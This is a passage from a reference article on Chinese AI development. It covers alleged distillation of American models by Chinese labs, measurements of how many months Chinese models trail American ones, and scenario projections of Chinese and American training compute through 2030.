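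The accusations grew over the year. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a June letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
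|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

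The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

These numbers do not measure how much the developers learned. At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI used, MiniMax's exchanges in February would total around 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Alibaba's would total 1.5 trillion. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

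A small number of exchanges can also matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but at the same length they would contain 1.5 billion tokens, more than a third of the R1 set. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

### How others responded

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. After the June letter, the state newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic named three months later.

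*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics outside China called Anthropic hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work themselves. Others thought Anthropic was trying to get its competitors regulated more tightly. Neither criticism shows that Anthropic's allegations are false, but only Anthropic can see most of the evidence.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the American companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy,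 "not merely a supplement", and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

The agencies' evidence on DeepSeek doesn't fully support their conclusion. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1, but most of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The original R1 might still have learned from older models on the list, such as GPT-4o.

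A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance's results cannot show what other Chinese developers would achieve without distillation, because it has more chips than most of them.

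### Attempts to stop it

American companies have mainly relied on technical defences. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, asks customers it suspects to prove their identity, and blocks requests that look like distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. The security agencies recommend that companies share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Customers who are wrongly suspected would then get worse answers too.

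Governments have done less about distillation itself. In April 2026 the White House promised in a memo to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. In July American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. By mid-October the United States had not put any company on its export blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

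The defences against distillation seem to have started working in the autumn. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it and instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards.

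The effect will be harder to isolate from now on, because the US government restricted rented chips at the same time. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed a licence to use large clusters of advanced American chips in other countries. The limit is roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The person who described Z.ai's delay expected this rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If it loses all its computing power abroad, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more.

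### What a student still has to do for itself

Developers who use distillation still need reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model needs large amounts of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. American models can make it easier to prepare for this training. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build the simulated environments in which Alibaba's models are trained. But Alibaba still has to run its models through millions of attempts on its own chips, which requires the fast memory that Chinese chipmakers lack.

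Distilled models may also perform better on tests than in use. A developer that collects answers to questions like those in popular benchmarks can raise its model's scores on those benchmarks without improving the model much elsewhere. The large difference between the MATH and GPQA results shows that a single test can be misleading.

The leaders' strongest defence is to withhold their best models. Anthropic has not released Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the public, and says it has seen no attempts to distil them. But a company that withholds a model gives up most of the revenue the model could earn, and may only delay distillation if it later releases a model of similar ability. Stronger safeguards cost less. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect answers on cybersecurity from Fable, the best Claude model on general sale, but gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's.

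### Why catching up is not overtaking

A distilled model learns from what an existing model can already do. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, and a Chinese developer spends a month collecting its answers and three months training on them. In May the Chinese model might match the January one, but frontier training compute would have grown 1.7-fold. The developer could then start again with the newest American model and would again finish months behind. By the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the delay for the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days on 3 December. Faster distillation would shorten the delay but could not put the Chinese model ahead.

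A student model can still surpass its teacher in some respects. It can combine the strengths of several teachers, and the security agencies say that Chinese developers collected answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It can also improve through its own reinforcement learning. To surpass all its teachers, it would need abilities that none of them has, and its developer would have to create those with its own research and chips. Distillation helps indirectly, because a developer that uses less compute to catch up has more left for that research. Epoch AI accepts that this makes it easier to leap ahead later, but richer rivals can still spend more on looking for new methods.

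In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States. The difference would matter most if American developers slowed down. If American companies stopped releasing better models, distillation could bring Chinese developers close to the best ones already on sale, but any further progress would depend on China's own chips, researchers and data.

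## Why the gap between the models is only months

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

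Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about one to eight months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes in July. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, on a third index.

| Chinese model | Date | Tests | Months behind |
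|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Chosen by CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |

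The last two rows differ only in the date. A lag grows by one day each day until the next Chinese release. Raschka counts from 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag would be only 52 days if he counted from the model's announcement on 23 October.

New American models can also change the rankings within weeks. At its launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

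Raschka's comparison covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max is better than K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lag is shorter than 93 days.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described K3's release as the end of the American advantage. But in Epoch AI's first tests on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both of which K3 is good at, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index.

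CAISI and Epoch AI do more than average the scores. They estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In CAISI's version:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Easy tests therefore add little to a strong model's score, however many there are. CAISI still chooses some weights itself, counting its five subject areas equally. The ECI depends less on such choices, and it accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

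Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before it saw the results, found DeepSeek V4-Pro within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

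Besides tuning, another possible reason is that open models may catch up on older tests while the best closed models move ahead on harder ones. SemiAnalysis compared models on a fixed set of four tests and found that Meta's open Llama 2 scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024. Two models that score the same on such a set could still score differently on harder tests.

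Cybersecurity tests, which often require many steps, mostly give longer lags. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, and somewhat further behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

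It is less clear whether the lag is also longer for coding agents. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* says the American advantage there is large and shows no sign of closing, but gives no measurements. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind, about the same as on the ECI. Their task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models, which suggests the gap is closing.

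Scores also don't show how many tokens a model used to get them. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens during the Intelligence Index tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Finally, all these comparisons use public release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays distorts the comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* guesses that the true lag is about a month longer than release dates show, because American safety testing takes longer.

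The same article forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. They may have reached it sooner. K3.1 Pro ranks above Fable 5 in Raschka's figures, and Fable 5's ECI score of 160 is almost the same as the article's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro also scored above Fable 5 on the ECI, China would have needed six and a half months to reach that level. But K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis's index than on the ECI, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

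### From a compute deficit to a lag in months

A large deficit in compute can produce a short lag because the frontier moves so fast. Developers train with more compute each year and also get more out of each unit. The product of the two is called effective compute. Suppose that it grows by a factor g a year at the frontier, and that a follower has k times less of it than the leader. The leader was at the follower's present level when its own effective compute was k times smaller, so:

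lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Compute for frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. Growth from better methods is harder to measure, but Moonshot's estimate that K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier, is a rough guide. Multiplying the two gives g = 12.5, or roughly 12. At that rate, a tenfold deficit equals a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or 11 months.

| Assumption | g | Lag with a threefold deficit | Lag with a tenfold deficit |
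|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs, no better methods | 5 | 8 months | 17 months |
| Runs grow 2.5-fold, methods 2.5-fold | 6.25 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Runs grow fivefold, methods 2.5-fold | 12 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Runs grow fivefold, methods fivefold | 25 | 4 months | 9 months |

The second row shows what would happen if training runs grew only as fast as the supply of new chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs cannot grow faster than the chip supply forever, and when their growth slows, the same deficit will mean a longer lag.

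The formula explains why China is months behind rather than many years, but it doesn't fully explain why the lag is so short. With g = 12, the average lag of seven months corresponds to a fourfold deficit in training compute, and the deficits in actual training runs have been larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 16 times as high. By the formula, a 16-fold deficit should mean a lag of about 13 months. But K2 Thinking's ECI score was 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, less than seven months before.

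DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 had the same ECI score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, but took about an eighth as much compute to train. Three months of ordinary progress in methods would have reduced the compute needed by only about a fifth.

The trend over time also fits the formula poorly. Epoch AI found that Chinese training runs were growing 2.9-fold a year and others 4.8-fold. At those rates, the lag should lengthen by more than two months every year, but in the British cybersecurity tests it is shrinking. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, only slightly more than the three months it found earlier. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert is also surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute.

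### Divided chips, customers and shared methods

Distillation from American models accounts for part of the difference, since it seems to make up for a severalfold shortage of compute. DeepSeek estimated internally that it would be nine months behind without distillation. At g = 12, that lag corresponds to a sixfold compute deficit, which is plausible for a company of its size.

The AI Futures Project also attributes the small gap to the division of American chips among many competing companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore had five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, a gap at least as large as the fivefold one the group estimated between the two countries. Dividing American chips helps China only if Chinese chips are less divided, and so far they are not. The argument better fits the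 group's scenario, in which Beijing pools most of China's chips.

American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute this way in 2025. If a Chinese competitor with a tenth as much total compute served nobody, it would have a fifth as much compute for research, and its expected lag would fall from 11 months to 8. This explanation therefore accounts for at most three months, and the real effect is smaller because Chinese developers have customers too, though a developer that publishes its weights can leave some of the serving to other companies using their own chips.

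Methods also spread quickly between developers, as the AI Futures Project points out. The formula already assumes that both sides have equally good methods. If new methods reached China late, each month of delay would add about 0.4 months to the lag, so a six-month delay would add just over two months. Ordinary improvements could therefore spread quite slowly without putting China much further behind.

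Reasoning models were a breakthrough that improved efficiency much more than most new methods do, according to Epoch AI. A follower that took a year to copy them would have fallen far behind, but DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI announced its own, o1.

Some of the difference may also come from comparing the wrong training runs. The best American models are not always the ones that took the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored about three points lower on the ECI. A Chinese developer can therefore match the best American model without using as much compute as the largest American run.

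### When AI speeds up AI research

The lag could grow even if the ratio of Chinese to American compute stayed the same. The most likely cause is AI that helps develop better AI. Companies with more chips can run more copies of their best models as researchers and test more of the resulting ideas. They can also use models that nobody else has yet.

Suppose a follower starts with a threefold deficit in effective compute, or a lag of five months. The leader's models then speed up its research, so its methods improve fivefold a year while the follower's still improve 2.5-fold. Both continue to increase their training compute fivefold a year. After one year the deficit has doubled to sixfold, and the lag is almost seven months. After two years the deficit is twelvefold, and the lag is more than nine months.

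If the follower's research sped up just as much, the lag would shrink to four months, because the follower would make up the same threefold deficit in less time. The effect on China therefore depends on whether its developers speed up too. They could get similar help from their own models a few months later, as Moonshot did when an early version of K3 wrote much of its low-level code, but they would have fewer chips to run those models on. A shortage of chips would also slow American developers, since AI systems doing research need compute for experiments just as human researchers do.

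Some signs suggest that progress at the frontier is speeding up. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators think Anthropic's pace has doubled. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. Anthropic was therefore pulling away from the Chinese developers, while OpenAI was improving no faster than they were. Fable 5.2 also beat the trend in November, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

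Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. It also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use significantly more capable models to improve later ones, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. The wait would be about as long as K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's measure. If American companies waited and Chinese ones did not, the Americans could lose most of their head start in using such models for research.

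User feedback could give the leaders a further advantage. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers may come to dominate by training their models directly on this feedback. Developers who publish their weights see less of it, because many people run the models outside the developers' own services.

### How much ability a few months can represent

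When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can be a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in ability than before. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was probably six months behind American models, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, a six-month lag means that American models can complete tasks about twice as long as Chinese models can. If it doubles every four months, the tasks are almost three times as long.

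How much the gap matters depends on the work. Mozilla estimates that, with a lag of 4.4 months, the best open model can complete a task of about seven hours half the time when the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task half the time. A customer with shorter tasks might do equally well with the Chinese model and pay less. A developer that wants AI to carry out long research projects would notice the difference much more.

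## How large Chinese training runs could be by 2030

By the end of 2030, a Chinese developer might be able to do a training run of 2.5 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP without any new foreign chips. That would be 100 to 600 times the estimate for Kimi K3's training run. Projections for the largest American run in 2030 are higher, from 5 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The Chinese figure depends most on how many of China's chips go to one developer.

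### Published projections

Most forecasts estimate how many chips a company or country will have, not how large a single run will be. The most detailed one for China is Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2030. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million memory wafers a month by then and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other estimates put the capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would cut Huawei's output to 8 to 13 million H100e. Even the higher range is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

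The scenario also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications it has not announced. Epoch AI assumes that the 980 will be eight times as fast as the Ascend 950, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. Processor dies could run short first. If the extra speed comes mostly from extra silicon and yields do not improve, SMIC would have to process roughly 85,000 to 125,000 wafers a month for this one chip. The expansion plan that Tom's Hardware described would give SMIC capacity for 100,000 wafers a month for all its advanced chips.

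The Chinese government's target is lower. The industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 × 10^18 FLOP per second of AI computing power by 2030, up from 2,185 × 10^18 in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). The target equals about 10 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit numbers, or 5 million if it refers to 8-bit numbers. Capacity grew 177% in the year to June, but it needs to grow only about 40% a year to reach the target. Either the ministry expects to beat its target or it expects chips to become much harder to get.

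Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering expects China's share of the world's computing capacity to rise from 21% to 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). He puts the American share at 46%. Epoch AI's current figures for AI chips are 10% for China and 72% for the United States, so Wu's figures probably include a lot of ordinary computing as well.

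The research firm Bernstein estimated that China could match American computing power by 2035, or have more than three times as much if a power shortage held the United States back. According to AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, the estimate depends on China adding more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and investing nearly $1 trillion in AI data centres. Chinese chips, now about a quarter as efficient as American ones, could become more than half as efficient by 2035.

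Bernstein starts from a sevenfold American advantage. If the United States doubled every year, China would have to grow 2.5-fold every year to close that gap in nine years. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen until 2028. It projects that Nvidia's output would quadruple between 2026 and 2028, while Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make little more in 2028 than it made with HBM from all sources in 2026. Parity by 2035 therefore requires very fast Chinese growth in the 2030s, a sharp American slowdown, or both.

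Two other forecasts depend on American policy. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if Washington enforces its export controls badly, or last until 2035 and beyond if it enforces them well. DIGITIMES uses three scenarios for American policy to assess China's chances of catching up in data centres. Power supply and local politics are slowing American construction, but DIGITIMES still expects the United States to keep a substantial lead in installed capacity through 2030 (*In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces*, 2026). The lead in computing power would be larger than the lead in gigawatts, because American sites get more computing from each watt.

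### From a stock of chips to a training run

The scenarios below are this reference's own estimate, not a published forecast. They all use the same conversion, for one million H100e running for 120 days (10.4 million seconds) at 35% utilisation:

10^6 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (10.4 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The calculation uses the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the result, but American developers could do that too. The utilisation figure is generous for Huawei's chips, since Cunningham assumes 30% and then subtracts a large allowance for failures and restarts.

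DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). They would equal about 80,000 H100s, so DeepSeek may soon be able to do a training run of 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the estimate for K3.

A forecast also needs the share of the country's chips that one developer could use for a single run. VNET's campus at Ulanqab has about 4% of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. The cluster that ByteDance planned with Oracle in Southeast Asia would have about 15% of the total at the end of 2026. The scenarios therefore assume a share of 5 to 15%.

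So far, developers have used much less than that. K3's run needed the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s for 120 days, or 0.2% of the chips inside China. The results are therefore estimates of what a developer could train if it gave one run priority over customers and experiments.

### Four scenarios

Every scenario starts with about 3 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figures imply up to 1.9 million at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies will have made about 1.1 million more in 2026. The scenarios keep all these chips in use through 2030, which raises the estimates, and leave out future smuggling, which lowers them.

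In the first scenario, China adds only chips made in its own factories with its own memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028. With a rough figure for 2027 and an allowance for other chipmakers, Chinese companies add 2 million H100e over 2027 and 2028, for a total of 5 million. If national output then doubles each year from about 1.5 million in 2028, the total reaches 14 million by the end of 2030. If Huawei instead makes 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, the total reaches 24 million.

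If licensed imports resume and Beijing accepts them, China might get one to three million H200s a year from 2027, on top of its own output. The lower number is slightly more than Washington approved between December 2025 and May 2026. McGuire considered the higher number for the Council on Foreign Relations. These imports would add 2 to 6 million H100e by the end of 2028 and 4 to 12 million by the end of 2030, or more if Washington later allowed faster chips.

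Overseas rental could add even more if Washington dropped the licence requirement it introduced in November 2026. Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e overseas at the end of 2025. Growth of 50 to 80% a year would bring this to 3 to 6 million by the end of 2028 and 8 to 19 million by the end of 2030. Sites large enough for this are already being built. In June, Epoch AI expected one at Nusajaya in Malaysia to reach 490,000 H100e in October, six times as much as Huawei's Horinger campus, though the Malaysian site's users are not known. Money might limit this growth, since Reuters reported that Bernstein expected Chinese companies to invest only $147 billion in AI in 2027.

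In the last scenario, the United States and its allies tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, memory and rental at the same time. Chinese factories then make half as many chips in 2027 and 2028, which leaves a total of 4 million H100e. By 2030 the total is 5.5 million if output stops growing, or 8.5 million if it keeps doubling from the lower level. The halving is a guess. Stockpiled machines would reduce the loss at first, but a ban on spare parts and repairs could increase it.

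### The largest American run

The size of American sites is the best guide for 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e, enough for 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 120 days. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it would reach about 12 million H100e by the end of 2028, enough for 4.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 120 days.

An older forecast falls within that range. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, 225 runs a month would total about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP over four months.

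Forecasts for 2030 rely more on trends. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models would take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, which would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP if Grok 4 is the starting point.

An estimate based on power is lower. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Google's Omaha site should need 0.44 kilowatts per H100e in 2028. If efficiency improves by 40% a year for two more years and cooling adds 20%, each H100e would need 0.27 kilowatts in 2030. A run could then use 15 to 59 million H100e and reach 0.5 to 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

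The table gives chips in millions of H100e and runs in units of 10^27 FLOP. All its figures are forecasts.

| Scenario | Chips, end of 2028 | Largest run | Chips, end of 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese chips and memory added | 5 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 14 to 24 | 2.5 to 13 |
| Licensed imports resumed | 7 to 11 | 1.3 to 5.9 | 18 to 36 | 3.2 to 19 |
| Overseas rental left open | 8 to 11 | 1.4 to 5.9 | 22 to 43 | 4.0 to 23 |
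| Controls tightened | 4 | 0.7 to 2.2 | 5.5 to 8.5 | 1.0 to 4.6 |
| **Largest American run** | | **13 to 43** | | **50 to 500** |

The top of the Chinese range is below the bottom of the American range in every scenario. The scenario with only Chinese supply is closest to policy in December 2026. In that scenario, comparing the geometric middles of the ranges, the American run would be about 15 times as large as the Chinese one in 2028 and 28 times as large in 2030. Grok 4 took about 20 times as much compute as K3 is estimated to have taken, so the gap would stay roughly as wide as it is now. The increase between 2028 and 2030 is not reliable, because the highest American figure for 2030 comes from extending a trend. If we use only the forecast based on power, the multiple for 2030 is just under 20.

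Past growth suggests that actual Chinese runs will be towards the lower end of the range or below it. If the largest runs grow 2.9- to 3.5-fold a year from K3's size, the rate Epoch AI measured, they will use 3 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 and 2.4 to 5.4 × 10^27 at the end of 2030. A developer could exceed the trend in 2028 by using a larger share of its chips for one run, but it would have to give up more research and customers.

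### Which assumptions matter most

In the base case, there are 20 million H100e in 2030, and one developer uses 10% of them for a training run of 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Run (10^27 FLOP) | Highest as a multiple of lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips used in one run | 5% to two-thirds | 3.6 to 48 | 13 |
| Chips available to China | 5.5 to 43 million H100e | 2.0 to 15 | 8 |
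| Length of the run | 90 days to 9 months | 5.4 to 16 | 3 |
| Utilisation | 20 to 40% | 4.1 to 8.2 | 2 |

The share of China's chips used for a single training run affects the result most only because the range includes a national project with two-thirds of the country's chips. If the share ranged only from 5 to 15%, it would change the result by a factor of three, and the total number of chips would matter more.

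The factors that determine that number change over time. By the end of 2028, imports or rental would add at least 2 million H100e, while tighter equipment controls would remove only about 1 million. By the end of 2030, tighter controls would remove 8.5 to 15.5 million, as much as imports or rental might add, because the controls would slow Chinese memory production just as it was due to grow fastest. Imports and rental therefore matter more to a government concerned mainly with 2028, while chipmaking machines matter more to one concerned with the 2030s.

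Longer runs would help a developer that is short of chips, and they have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. Chinese developers could still lengthen their runs after American developers reach the limit, but by this estimate that would make up for at most about a twofold shortfall in chips.

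### Whether Chinese electricity would run short

Electricity would not limit AI training in China as a whole. At the Horinger campus's present efficiency, with 30% added for cooling and losses, each H100e needs about 2.7 kilowatts. The 14 to 24 million H100e in the scenario with only Chinese supply would need 38 to 66 gigawatts in 2030. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by then (Gordon 2026, *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*).

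Imports lead to the highest power demand inside China, since rented chips use other countries' power. If all 36 million H100e in the upper import case were as inefficient as those Epoch AI expects Horinger to add by early 2028, they would need about 140 gigawatts, or roughly a third of the spare capacity. In practice, H200s would need much less. But even 66 gigawatts is more than Wood Mackenzie expects all Chinese data centres to use on average in 2030, so grid companies would have to plan for far more demand than that forecast implies.

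A single site could run short of electricity much sooner. With only Chinese supply, the largest run in 2030 would use 0.7 to 3.6 million H100e, which would need 2 to 10 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. All the data centres in Ulanqab drew less than 1 gigawatt on average in the first half of 2026. Delivering 10 gigawatts to one campus would require new power lines and substations even in Inner Mongolia, and electricity could become the binding constraint at such a site. An American run drawing 10 gigawatts in 2030 would have about ten times as much computing power as a Chinese run drawing the same amount.

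Electricity would therefore limit training in China only if memory production grew very fast and one developer got an unusually large share of the chips. Even then, that developer could split the run among several sites or wait for more efficient chips. If Huawei halved the power needed per H100e, the largest site would need about 5 gigawatts.

### If Beijing pooled its chips

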